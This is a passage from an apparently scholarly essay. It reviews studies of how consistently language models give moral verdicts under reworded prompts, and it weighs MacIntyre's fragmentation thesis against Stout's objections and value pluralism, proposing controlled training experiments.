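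The evidence on aesthetic judgments is similarly incomplete. Researchers have measured models' preferences between names and their guesses about emojis, but not whether rewording a question changes which of two films a model rates as better. Liga and colleagues' pairs on aesthetics, prudence and manners have obvious answers. There are also no comparable figures from people who judged both moral dilemmas and contested facts or films in the same sessions.

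Liga and colleagues' study includes 23 sets of twins that could help to fill several of these gaps. Twins describe the same act and differ only in who bears the consequences. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while driving off without fastening your own is mainly a prudential one. The models often judged the moral version more strongly and never clearly judged it less strongly. These cases are all settled, but researchers could write contested twins in the same way. Both versions might ask whether a woman should leave a secure job to start a business, with only her own savings at risk in one and her children's college fund at risk in the other. If neutral edits flipped verdicts on the moral version more often than on the prudential one at the same measured margin, the difference would be hard to attribute to format or topic. Detecting even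 a large difference would require roughly ten times as many twins as the study contains.

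## Tests that vary the moral sources or the stage of training

Another test of the fragmentation hypothesis uses only moral questions and varies the suspected cause. If conflicting moral sources make a model's verdicts flip, the verdicts should flip less often on topics where people agree, when a prompt tells the model to follow one moral tradition, and in a model whose training text contained only one moral source. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version should also show at which stage of training the contradictions appear.

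### Contested topics before and after post-training

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. GPT-4 wrote several related questions about each topic, paraphrased them, and classified the topics as controversial, such as euthanasia, or uncontroversial, such as national parks. The researchers also tested 165 people, of whom 84 answered related questions about a topic and 81 answered paraphrases of the same question.

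Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Conflicting sources and general brittleness would each produce a gap like this, and the way GPT-4 wrote the questions may have widened it. Among the English questions about the United States, "yes" expressed support for the topic in 94% of questions on uncontroversial topics but only 65% of those on controversial ones. A model that answered "yes" to every question would therefore appear more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia.

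*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that inserting morally irrelevant emotional images and stories into moral benchmarks could shift models' judgments by over 30%, even in unambiguous scenarios.

Moore and colleagues found that base models were generally more consistent than their post-trained versions, with the apparent exception of Llama 3 on paraphrases, and that their consistency varied less from topic to topic. On their scale of inconsistency, which runs from 0 to about 0.46 for questions with two answers, the post-trained Llama 3 averaged 0.19 across topics, with about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Its base model averaged 0.12, with about 0.2 and 0.1 on the same two topics. These results weaken the case for the fragmentation hypothesis. If models inherit the conflict from their training text, it should already be visible in the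 base model, especially on the topics people argue about most.

But the scale measures differences in probability rather than counting flips. It uses a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart probability distributions are. The researchers took the probabilities a model gave to each answer, found the distribution closest on average to all of them, and calculated the average distance from it. A nearly undecided model can therefore reverse its verdict and still get a low score. The table shows this for a model that answers two questions on one topic.

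| Probability of "supports" on the two questions | Does the verdict flip? | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | Yes | 0.46 |
| 77% and 23% | Yes | 0.20 |
| 55% and 45% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 99% and 60% | No | 0.20 |

(These scores are square roots of the divergence in natural-log units, which reproduces the published maximum.)

The base model's score of 0.2 on euthanasia is consistent with repeated reversals at 77% confidence, and the post-trained model's 0.4 with repeated reversals at 97% confidence, so the two could have changed their verdicts equally often. The base model's narrow range of scores, from 0.07 to 0.20, also fits this reading, because a model with weak preferences on every topic would be neither perfectly consistent nor sharply contradictory on any of them. Counting people's answers as all or nothing also raises their scores, so the human average of 0.29 doesn't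 show that people changed their verdicts more often than Llama 3 did.

A base model may also favour certain answer letters largely regardless of the question, which would make it look consistent. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which tests whether incentives pull models away from their own moral judgments, guards against this by giving the base and post-trained versions of a model the same plain text to complete and comparing each scenario with a matched one without the incentive. It still treats the base model's result as only descriptive, because the plain-text format misrepresents chat models. A comparison of flip rates would need similar precautions.

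Even a real increase in flips after post-training wouldn't rule out an inherited conflict, because post-training can amplify small differences. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of training a model to earn a reward without moving too far from its base model:

p(answer) ∝ p_base(answer) × exp(β × reward)

A larger β lets training move the model further from its starting point. Suppose a base model is equally likely to support or oppose euthanasia in each of two wordings of a question. The reward is 0.2 higher for support in the first wording and 0.2 higher for opposition in the second. With β = 10, the trained model favours support by 88 to 12 in the first wording and opposition by the same margin in the second. Post-training would have produced this flip, but the rewards could differ between the wordings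 because raters had rival moral outlooks or because of a quirk of the wording.

Work on models' internal activity suggests that pretraining and post-training both matter. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that moral concepts form distinct directions during pretraining, and that post-training strengthens or compresses them, depending on the developer's methods. In *One Model, Many Morals*, 96.4% of the training documents that matched OLMo 2's English moral answers came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. These percentages don't settle which stage matters more, because there is so much more pretraining text that it would supply most of the matches anyway.

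### Whether human disagreement predicts a model's inconsistency

Comparing human disagreement with a model's inconsistency item by item is a more precise test than sorting topics into two groups, which discards most of the information about how much people disagree.

Outside moral verdicts, there is some evidence that models contradict themselves more when people have no clear preference. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had models choose the better argument in 15,000 pairs that people had already rated for quality, then reversed the order of the arguments. A model with 31 billion parameters changed its preference in 16.6% of pairs whose arguments people rated about equally, and in 2.6% of pairs where people strongly preferred one argument. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the rates were 35.1% and 22.7%. The smaller model often contradicted itself even where people clearly agreed, so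 much of its inconsistency must have another cause.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided human annotators. That doesn't show that any one model contradicts itself on those texts. Two studies of the spread in a single model's own ratings found weaker links to human disagreement. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) calculated this spread from the probabilities a model gave to the possible ratings of a chatbot answer, and found little or no correlation with the spread of human ratings. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) found that models' ratings varied less than people's, and that the items on which the models' ratings varied most were often not the ones that divided people.

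The closest moral evidence comes from Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), who used 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as the tea case in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They rewrote the posts to remove the forum's language and asked each of ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the share of GPT models' verdicts that called the conduct acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, as when people split 50–50 and a model splits 84–16. Models often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in choices between transplant patients, where models rarely expressed indecision but people often did.

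These results count against the simplest version of the source explanation, in which a model picks a moral source at random in proportion to how people divide. If it did that, rerunning the prompt would reproduce the human split. But a model can give the same verdict on every run of one wording and the opposite verdict on every run of another, as it would if the wording determined which source prevailed. Researchers could therefore test whether neutral edits flip verdicts more often on questions where people disagree more. They could start by counting the commenters' votes on each of the posts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva have already edited. A similar analysis of contested factual questions would show whether any link is specific to morality.

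### Holding one tradition fixed

If a model contradicts itself just as often while reasoning within one moral tradition, switching between traditions can't explain its contradictions. *Incoherent by Design?* applies this idea to deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism and virtue ethics. For each of four scenarios, the researchers wrote three prompts in the spirit of each tradition. They gave the prompts to three models and checked every pair of answers to the same scenario and tradition for logical conflicts.

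The paper reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the deontological prompts about lying to a mother with dementia, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. According to the paper's tables, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted across the whole study, or about 18%. The rate was 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics. All three models were small (7 to 20 billion parameters), and Llama 3.1 8B accounted for 10 of the 19 conflicts. Because the researchers collected only one answer to each prompt, they couldn't measure how many of these conflicts would arise by chance.

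The prompts were also not equivalent. In the dementia scenario, the mother keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One prompt presents this lie as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth and ends with "Is this morally correct?" The other two present telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above her well-being and end with the same question. The question is therefore about lying in the first prompt and about telling the truth in the other two, so a model with a consistent view should answer them differently. Each prompt also describes the act in terms that invite a "no".

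Even the conflict that the paper works through for this scenario is hard to see in ordinary language. One of Llama's answers was that whether the lie was right depended on motivations and consequences. Another was that the right choice depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. The researchers counted these as conflicting because they translated the first into logic as a description and the second as an obligation. Most readers would probably take both answers to mean that the case is difficult.

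The prompts also did not hold the models to one moral tradition, because they only hinted at which one to use. In reply to a supposedly utilitarian prompt about library funding, Llama set the benefit to the greatest number of users against a principle of equal access, which is not utilitarian. Some of the conflicts could therefore have come from switching between traditions, which the study was meant to exclude.

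Explicit instructions may hold a model to one standard more effectively than brief cues do. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave models a 57-item questionnaire about what matters to them. People who rate one value highly tend to rate compatible values highly and conflicting ones lower, but models given the standard instructions didn't reproduce this pattern. When the researchers told each model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, the pattern closely resembled the human one. Just naming a value seems to be ineffective. When Moore and colleagues added the name of a single value, such as "universalism", to questionnaire items, unrelated values affected the answers more than the relevant one did.

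Rozen and colleagues found that supplying one standard made the answers fit together, which is roughly what the source explanation predicts. But the answers were questionnaire ratings rather than verdicts on cases, and a clear instruction might make a model more consistent on any subject. A better test would be to tell a model to apply one named tradition to a set of dilemmas, make neutral edits to them, and compare how often its verdicts flip with and without the instruction. As a control, researchers could run the same test on films, telling the model to judge them only by their suspense. If the instructions reduced flips equally for films and dilemmas, their clarity alone could explain the improvement.

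### Whether justifications switch

Researchers have also looked for switches between moral theories in models' written reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason through 1,200 benchmark cases in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement. The leading framework changed between consecutive steps 55.4–57.7% of the time. The same framework led in all four steps in only 16.4–17.8% of cases.

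These rates probably overstate how often the models changed their moral outlook. The leading framework typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small change of emphasis could put another one ahead. The prompts also encouraged switching by asking the models to consider intentions and context in the second step and to evaluate the case "from multiple perspectives" in the third, where all three models leaned towards utilitarianism. A consistent Thomist who followed the same steps would also discuss intentions in one and consequences in another. Human annotators rated the reasoning's coherence at about 81 out of 100 whether or not the framework was stable, although the researchers caution that their rating form may have been too crude to detect a difference.

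Switching frameworks within one answer also wouldn't explain a flip, which would require a switch between two answers to the same case. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) provides some evidence about switches between answers. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged 100 scenarios with extended reasoning on and off, and named the ethical framework behind each verdict. Changing the reasoning setting altered the verdict in 1–9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the named framework in 9–19%. For Claude, the figures were 1% and 9%. At least some changes of framework must therefore have left the verdict the same, as one would expect if different moral theories often support the same verdict.

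The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models chose from six frameworks but only two verdicts, so the framework had more ways to change. The named framework also differed between identical runs in 4–22 of the 100 scenarios, which makes it an unreliable sign of how a model reached its verdict. If conflicting moral sources caused the contradictions, verdict changes would have to coincide with framework changes more often than by chance. Other researchers could check this because Madur has released the raw responses, though they contain few verdict changes.

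The most suggestive result from Huang and colleagues comes from a persuasion experiment. They took 20 lines of reasoning that had kept to one framework and 20 that had switched, and challenged each with three kinds of argument. An appeal to consequences changed the model's stated judgment in 16 of the 20 cases with switching (80%) and 8 of the 20 without (40%). Appeals to authority worked almost every time in both groups. The appeal to consequences, a cue from one moral source, was therefore more effective where the model had already switched between sources, which fits the fragmentation hypothesis. However, an appeal to consequences is a relevant argument rather than a neutral edit, and the cases with switching may have been harder. The groups were also small.

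In a separate experiment, the researchers made models use only one of five moral frameworks at a time. For models that reasoned in steps, this restriction lowered agreement with the benchmarks' answers from 60.8% to 53.4%. The lower figure is an average over all five frameworks, and a strict follower of any one theory will sometimes reject the answer that most people give, so the drop doesn't show that models need several frameworks to reason well. For the same reason, accuracy is a poor measure of whether a single tradition makes a model more consistent.

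By other measures, models' justifications look much more uniform. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), models' answers to six dilemmas stayed at nearly the same stage of moral reasoning on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from obedience to universal principles. That scale measures the type of reasoning, so a Kantian and a utilitarian answer could both score near the top. Russo and colleagues found that ten values made up 81.6% of the values in models' explanations, with autonomy alone making up 22.3%. In people's explanations, the ten most common values made up only 35.2%. If these models contain conflicting moral sources, little of that variety appears in their explanations.

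### Training models on one moral source or several

Experiments with prompts can show only how a finished model uses what it has learned. To find out whether conflicting moral text causes models to contradict themselves, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different versions of the text.

Dierking and colleagues similarly used post-training to push copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards opposite sides of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. Early in training, the models chose the side they were trained towards on nearly all unseen questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had left out of the training data. With more training, the models became worse at taking the other side on request, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it.

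One-sided training can therefore change a model's values quickly and across topics. But the researchers measured which side a model favoured, not how often its answers flipped, and they averaged its answers over both orders of the options, which would hide any flips caused by order. In some runs they reversed 25% or 45% of the training labels to simulate disagreement. Because they chose those labels at random, neither side had distinctive wording that a later prompt could repeat.

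The decisive experiment would compare four groups of models that differ only in whether their moral text came from one source or several, and whether their factual text gave one account of events or conflicting ones. Every model would answer moral and factual questions before and after the same neutral edits to the wording. The flip rates below, meaning the share of answers that change after the edits, are invented to illustrate what three explanations predict. The moral rate comes first and the factual rate second.

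| Moral text | Factual text | Brittleness alone | Conflict matters equally | Moral conflict matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source | One account | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| Several sources | One account | 10%, 10% | 20%, 10% | 20%, 10% |
| One source | Conflicting accounts | 10%, 10% | 10%, 20% | 10%, 13% |
| Several sources | Conflicting accounts | 10%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 13% |

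This design avoids the problem of matching margins. If text from several sources makes a model less decided and therefore more likely to flip, that correctly counts as an effect of the text in this experiment. Researchers should still measure the margins to learn how the effect comes about.

The moral and factual conflicts would have to be equally strong. For the factual text, researchers could invent a country with two schools of chroniclers, each with its own vocabulary, who disagree about as many events as the moral sources disagree about cases. The amount of text would also have to match. In their planted-fact experiment, Pham and colleagues handled this by building a second control set that reassigned the contradictory facts to new people. The models then saw a similar amount of text without the conflict, and the results hardly changed.

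Each side of a conflict must also be equally easy to recognise. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, networks could learn to predict from a math problem which wrong answer the training text would give. This cut the correct answer's share of the probability from about 55% to 43%. If the moralists had more distinctive styles than the chroniclers, a difference in flip rates might reflect style instead of morality.

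Researchers would need more groups of models to test MacIntyre's fragmentation thesis and not just the effect of disagreement. One group could learn from a single tradition whose members often disagree but settle their disputes by shared standards, as Aquinas does with his objections and replies. Another could learn from several complete traditions, and a third from short passages of the same traditions without the arguments that supported them. If the rate of disagreement were the same in all three, the thesis would predict the most flips in the third group and the fewest in the first.

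The main practical obstacle is that capable models have already been trained on text from many moral traditions. Further training on Thomist text would only add to what they learned from Locke, Kant and Reddit discussions. Researchers could train new models from scratch, but small ones may not be capable enough to judge a dispute about caffeine. They could instead teach an existing model invented moral codes with unfamiliar terms. That would keep the old sources from interfering, but real traditions give different meanings to shared words such as "wrong" and "duty", and this may be part of what makes them hard to keep apart.

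All the models should go through the same post-training and be tested before and after it. The flip rates from these tests would also show whether base models are as consistent as Moore and colleagues' scores suggest.

Finally, the researchers would need several independent training runs for each group, because two models trained on the same text can differ by chance. If flip rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, four runs per group, or 16 models in all, would give a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference between the effects of moral and factual conflict. That would be enough to detect the 7-point difference in the table's last column, but not a difference of 1 or 2 points.

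## What each result would mean for the fragmentation hypothesis

A fair comparison could have at least five results, each with different implications for the four premises of the fragmentation hypothesis: that the culture's moral language consists of remnants, that the training text records them, that training preserves the conflict between them, and that this conflict causes contradictory verdicts. None of the results would provide much evidence about the first premise, because it is a claim about history.

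| Result | What it would support | What it would weaken | Explanations that gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Moral questions are no less stable than matched questions on other subjects | None of the premises in particular | The causal premise, as an explanation of anything peculiar to morality | General brittleness, or disagreement of any kind |
| (b) Moral and aesthetic questions are both less stable than factual and arithmetic ones | Weakly, that training preserves rival standards | The idea that moral text plays a special part | A lack of mutual support among values, or rewards for answers that software can check |
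| (c) Moral questions stand alone, and flips follow moral sources and changes of justification | That training preserves rival moral sources and that they cause the flips | General brittleness | The fragmentation hypothesis and value pluralism |
| (d) Moral questions stand alone, but flips have no link to sources | That morality is a special case for models | The causal premise | Post-training, or conflicts within a single tradition |
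| (e) Moral verdicts are more stable than the rest | None of the premises | The causal premise, for the models tested | Wide moral agreement, or post-training that settles the conflict |

### If morality is not a special case

If models answer moral questions at least as consistently as matched questions on other subjects, the hypothesis has no extra moral inconsistency to explain. This result could arise in two ways. Disagreement might raise the flip rate equally in every subject, so that conflicting text causes contradictions about the fall of Rome as well as euthanasia. The causal premise would then be true in a sense, but MacIntyre's story of lost traditions would add nothing to the explanation. Or disagreement might not affect the flip rate in any subject, which would be direct evidence against the premise.

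A finding of no difference also has to be precise. With 100 questions per cell, for example, a measured excess of zero would be compatible with a true excess of 10 points. Researchers need to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as none.

If models contradict themselves more often on both moral and aesthetic questions than on factual and arithmetic ones, the difference is between evaluative and factual questions. This could be because values lack mutual support, as Queloz argues. It could also be because developers can automatically reward correct sums but not correct opinions about films or promises. Testing base models could help to separate these explanations, because nobody has rewarded their answers. If the gap appeared only after post-training, that would suggest the rewards caused it.

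A defender of the hypothesis might reply that critics also work with remnants of older traditions, such as classical rules about unity and Romantic ideas about originality. That may be true, but MacIntyre's account depends on the loss of a shared idea of what human life is for, and it isn't obvious why that loss should make judgments of a thriller's pacing inconsistent. Extending the hypothesis to every kind of evaluation would also remove the contrast that was supposed to test it.

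### If there is a moral excess

The hypothesis would get its strongest support if models contradicted themselves more on moral questions than on nonmoral ones and the flips followed moral sources. A cue to one source would shift verdicts on different cases in the directions that the mixture formula predicts, and the justifications would change with the verdicts. This would support both the premise that training preserves rival sources and the premise that they cause the contradictions.

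The change of justification is the weaker part of this evidence. Whatever makes a model's verdict flip, the old reasons no longer fit the new verdict, so general brittleness would also produce new justifications. The direction of the flips is harder to explain by brittleness, provided that researchers decide beforehand which cues point to which moral sources.

Existing evidence does not establish this. In *One Model, Many Morals*, utilitarian reasoning dominated across very different languages, and the remaining differences did not consistently match the outlooks of the communities that speak those languages.

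If models contradict themselves more on moral questions than on others, but the excess has no link to moral sources, that would suggest something else makes moral questions unusual for them. Developers may train models to be especially cautious on sensitive subjects, and that caution may vary with a prompt's tone. The conflict could also lie within a single tradition. In one scenario from *Incoherent by Design?*, company rules require a manager to dismiss an employee who has repeatedly broken the rules but is sorry and has had a hard time. One prompt presented leniency as the virtue of mercy, and another presented dismissal as the virtue of steadfastness. In its first answer, Llama allowed that dismissal might be the only right choice at a company that makes no exceptions, but in its second it insisted on looking for alternatives. The paper treats these answers as contradictory, although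 its summary of results records no conflict for Llama in this scenario. Whether or not the answers conflict, Aristotle could have recognised both virtues, so a model could waver between them without leaving his tradition.

This result would weaken the causal premise only if the researchers showed that their measure of moral sources works. Labels such as "utilitarian" and "Kantian" may be too coarse to detect the remnants MacIntyre has in mind, such as Locke's idea of rights without his theology. The researchers could test the measure by telling a model to answer as a Thomist or as a utilitarian and seeing whether the measure distinguishes the two.

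### If moral verdicts are unusually stable

Moral verdicts could also prove more consistent than answers to non-moral questions of similar difficulty. Madur gave five recent models ten pairs of moral scenarios, with the two versions in each pair differing only in wording. Every model reached the same verdict on both versions in at least nine pairs, with or without extended reasoning. Ten pairs is a small sample, since a model that is consistent on only 75% of such pairs would score nine or ten about a quarter of the time. The study also had no non-moral comparison. Still, with scores this high, current models may be no more inconsistent on moral questions than on comparable non-moral ones.

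Unusual stability on moral questions would be strong evidence against the causal premise for the models tested, but it would not affect the other premises. The reason for the stability would also matter. People may agree on most moral questions more than the famous debates suggest, so that the training text consistently supports one answer. Post-training may have taught the model to answer consistently where the text is divided. Or the model may call nearly everything acceptable, which would produce a low flip rate without much judgment. Confirming that the model still condemns clear wrongs would rule out this last explanation.

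### How far the strongest result should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a reader should learn from flips that follow moral sources. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the fragmentation hypothesis and general brittleness are equally likely, and that one of them must be right. The reader gives this result a 0.6 chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 0.1 chance if brittleness is the whole explanation. The odds then move from 1 to 1 to

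(0.5 × 0.6) : (0.5 × 0.1) = 6 : 1

and the probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 6/7, or about 0.86.

If the result does not appear, the probability of the hypothesis would fall to 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31, because the chance of any other outcome is 0.4 under the hypothesis and 0.9 under brittleness. Someone who counts a positive result in favour of the hypothesis but explains away every negative one isn't using the experiment as a test.

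This estimate depends heavily on the 0.1 probability that brittleness would produce the result. That probability might be 0.3 if researchers chose their cues loosely, or if religious phrases suggested which answer the user wanted. The probability of the fragmentation hypothesis would then rise only to 0.67. Repeating the experiment on ten models wouldn't multiply the odds by six each time, because the models share much of their training text and any flaw in the design would affect all of them.

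The bigger problem is that value pluralism could predict the same result. If liberty and equality really conflict, people will defend each in its own vocabulary, and a model could switch between the two vocabularies even if neither is a remnant of anything. Suppose the reader keeps the hypothesis at 0.5 but divides the other half equally between pluralism and brittleness:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the result | Probability after |
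|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation hypothesis | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Value pluralism | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| General brittleness | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The probability of the hypothesis now rises by 0.13 instead of 0.36. That gain comes entirely from brittleness, because pluralism gains too, and the hypothesis remains exactly twice as likely as pluralism. The combined probability of the hypothesis and pluralism rises from 0.75 to 0.95, so the reader should become much more confident that conflicting moral considerations of some kind cause the flips. But the result gives no reason to prefer MacIntyre's account of where the conflict came from. If the probability of the result under pluralism were 0.3, half of what it is under the hypothesis, the probability of the hypothesis would rise to 0.75.

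For stronger evidence, researchers need an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results, such as comparing models trained on complete traditions with models trained on fragments of them. Suppose the models trained on fragments produced many more flips, and the probability of that result was 0.6 under the fragmentation hypothesis, 0.2 under pluralism and 0.1 under brittleness. The probability of the fragmentation hypothesis would then rise from 0.63 to about 0.85.

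### What post-training could hide or create

The hypothesis is about what models inherit from their training text, but most people use post-trained assistants. If post-training has made one moral source dominant, a low flip rate in the assistant reflects the developers' choices and is weak evidence about the training text.

Post-training can also introduce a conflict. Suppose a company's guidelines tell raters to reward both respect for users' choices and warnings about health risks. In the tea case from the Reddit study, the first rule favours the girlfriend's autonomy and the second favours the narrator's concern about caffeine. An assistant trained on both rules could change its verdict whenever the prompt's wording shifted between autonomy and health. Its verdicts would follow the moral language and its justifications would change to match, as the fragmentation hypothesis predicts, but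 the cause would be the company's guidelines rather than a moral conflict dating from the Enlightenment.

Testing base models would help to separate these possibilities. Flips that follow moral sources in a base model but disappear in its assistant would indicate that post-training hid a conflict inherited from pretraining. Flips that appear only in the assistant would suggest that post-training created the conflict or greatly amplified it. An inherited conflict should also be visible during pretraining, and because moral concepts take shape early, researchers could look for it in copies of the model saved well before any training on human ratings. Reblitz-Richardson reports that a model's encoding of moral content keeps becoming more robust after probe accuracy levels off, but robust encoding doesn't guarantee steady verdicts.

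### Stout's objection and MacIntyre's reply

The premise that modern moral language is fragmented has critics. In *Ethics after Babel* (1988), the American philosopher of religion Jeffrey Stout argues that moral disagreement rests on wide agreement. According to Quirk's *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, Stout draws on Donald Davidson's philosophy of language. Suppose a translator thinks a foreign word means "slavery", but its speakers seem to disagree with her about nearly everything to do with slavery, including whether it involves people. She should conclude that she has mistranslated the word. People must therefore share many beliefs about a subject before they can disagree about it, so no dispute is hopeless in principle.

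Stout adds that modern societies agree on many moral platitudes, such as "Slavery is wrong", and share a common language of human rights. When they face a new problem, they put together an answer from whatever moral ideas are available. He calls this *bricolage*, a French word for improvising with odds and ends. In passages quoted in Rowland Jones's *Doing God in Public* (2011), Stout says that MacIntyre underestimates how much agreement about the good already exists and overestimates how much people need in order to reason together. Stout thinks the mix of moral ideas that MacIntyre sees as wreckage is normal and usable. His later book, *Democracy and Tradition*, treats modern democracy as a tradition in its own right, one that *Beyond Theologies of Resentment* (2006) describes as richer than most defenders and critics of liberalism recognise.

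The philosopher Timothy Chappell raised a closely related objection, asking of moral disagreement, "When was it ever otherwise?" In *What More Needs to Be Said?*, MacIntyre (2008) agrees that earlier societies, including classical Athens, had many moral conflicts. But he replies that modern ones are peculiar because people appeal to an impersonal standard as if it could settle the matter, yet plainly have no hope of changing their opponents' minds by argument. He concedes that *After Virtue* explained the loss of a human purpose inadequately because he was trying to avoid metaphysics. He now argues that questions about how to act have true or false answers only because human beings have a purpose by nature.

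Agreement on platitudes would probably not trouble MacIntyre. In a passage from *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), reproduced in Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment blinded us*, he writes that modern societies often fail to acknowledge their deepest disagreements, which are "disguised by a rhetoric of consensus".

Quirk uses this to reply directly to Stout. People may all accept that slavery is wrong but disagree about what counts as slavery. They may also agree that we should not do evil to bring about good, but a defender of terrorism against a tyranny can answer that killing the regime's passive supporters isn't evil. To settle such disputes, people need either a shared skill in applying general rules or what Quirk calls middle-level principles, such as that it is unjust to adopt a military strategy that relies on systematically harming non-combatants. Quirk doubts that liberal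 societies have enough of either, but he accepts that this is largely an empirical question.

The philosopher Alan Donagan, who was no ally of MacIntyre's, found a similar gap when he reviewed Stout's *Ethics after Babel* in the London Review of Books. Stout had compared the abortion debate to cosmologists' disagreement about the origin of the universe. Donagan objected that the cosmologists accept the same physics and lack only data, whereas both sides of the abortion debate think they already have the right principles. Because some of those principles contradict each other, no combination of them can be supported by all of the principles.

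Davidson's argument seems sound but too weak to decide the matter. It shows that people who disagree must have a great deal in common, but that may not include what they would need to resolve their disagreement.

### What each philosopher would expect of a model

Neither philosopher was writing about language models, but their views suggest different predictions. If Stout is right, a model's moral verdicts should flip only in a limited set of hard cases, and reasoning at length and drawing on several moral vocabularies should make those flips less common. If MacIntyre is right, a model's verdicts should be stable on platitudes but start to flip when it has to apply them. The model should shift between moral vocabularies without explaining why one takes priority, and further reasoning should not make its verdicts agree.

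Madur's results give some support to both Stout and MacIntyre. When they answered without extended reasoning, all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. This looks like the wide agreement that Stout describes, although the models come from companies with similar data and perhaps similar aims. But the models gave different kinds of reasons. Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59% of its answers utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 leaned more than the others towards duty-based ethics. MacIntyre would expect roughly this pattern, in which verdicts agree but reasons don't, from people who share little more than platitudes.

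On the other 21 scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with extended reasoning, which seems to favour Stout. However, Madur had picked these scenarios because the models disagreed on them, so a second set of answers would probably show more agreement by chance. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed.

Huang and colleagues tested a prediction they associate with MacIntyre, that models would reason better if they kept to one ethical framework. Reasoning in steps improved agreement with benchmark answers only when the models could mix frameworks. This resembles successful bricolage, the useful combination of pieces from different frameworks. But the benchmark answers come from the same mixed culture as the training text, so mixing frameworks would also improve agreement if that culture's morality were fragmented.

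The measurements conflict on a more relevant question, whether a model has good reasons for moving from one framework to another. Human annotators considered the changes of framework logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments, but an automated measure gave answers an average score of only about 0.19 out of 1. Answers that never changed framework automatically scored 1, and these made up 17.7% of Llama's answers, so the answers that did change framework must have contributed almost nothing to its score. Until someone explains this discrepancy, models could be switching frameworks either skilfully or without explanation.

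Quirk's distinction suggests a better test. Researchers could write moral questions at three levels of generality, such as whether slavery is wrong, whether forced labour without pay always counts as slavery, and whether a particular prison's work programme does. They would also write a factual series, from whether smoking causes cancer to whether it caused one patient's tumour. Flip rates will probably rise in both series, because specific cases are harder. MacIntyre's view predicts a steeper rise in the moral series, starting with the middle-level principles, while Stout's predicts that answers at the middle level will stay mostly consistent.

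### Why a model cannot settle the question about culture

Even a clear result would not settle MacIntyre's thesis about modern culture. Consistency in a model can't refute it, partly because a company could train an assistant to follow a single code in a fragmented society. The people in such a society may also seem consistent. MacIntyre argues that modern life is compartmentalised, so people attend to themselves in one role at a time, which reduces both their inner conflict and their self-awareness. Quirk cites a sociologist's study of corporate managers, one of whom said that what is right in the company is whatever the person above you wants, and differs from what is right at home or in church. A model that had learned from such people might answer consistently as long as every prompt came from the same part of life. Researchers could test for this by describing the same conflict in the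 language of a management report and in that of a family letter.

Inconsistency in a model can't prove the thesis either. A model trained on equal parts medieval Catholic, Confucian and classical Islamic writing might contradict itself constantly, even though each of those communities had its own ways of settling disputes and none was fragmented. Real corpora also pool the writing of people who never argued with one another, so some of a model's conflicts may not exist in any one society.

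Text also leaves out much of what MacIntyre means by a tradition. Quirk, following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, argues that people understand one another through habits and skills that they can't fully state as beliefs. A monastery teaches novices how to apply a rule largely by having them live under it. A model trained on the monastery's whole library would learn the rule and the commentaries without having lived under the rule, so it might answer inconsistently where the monks did not. In that sense, any model learns its moral concepts apart from practice, even if the culture that produced them was coherent.

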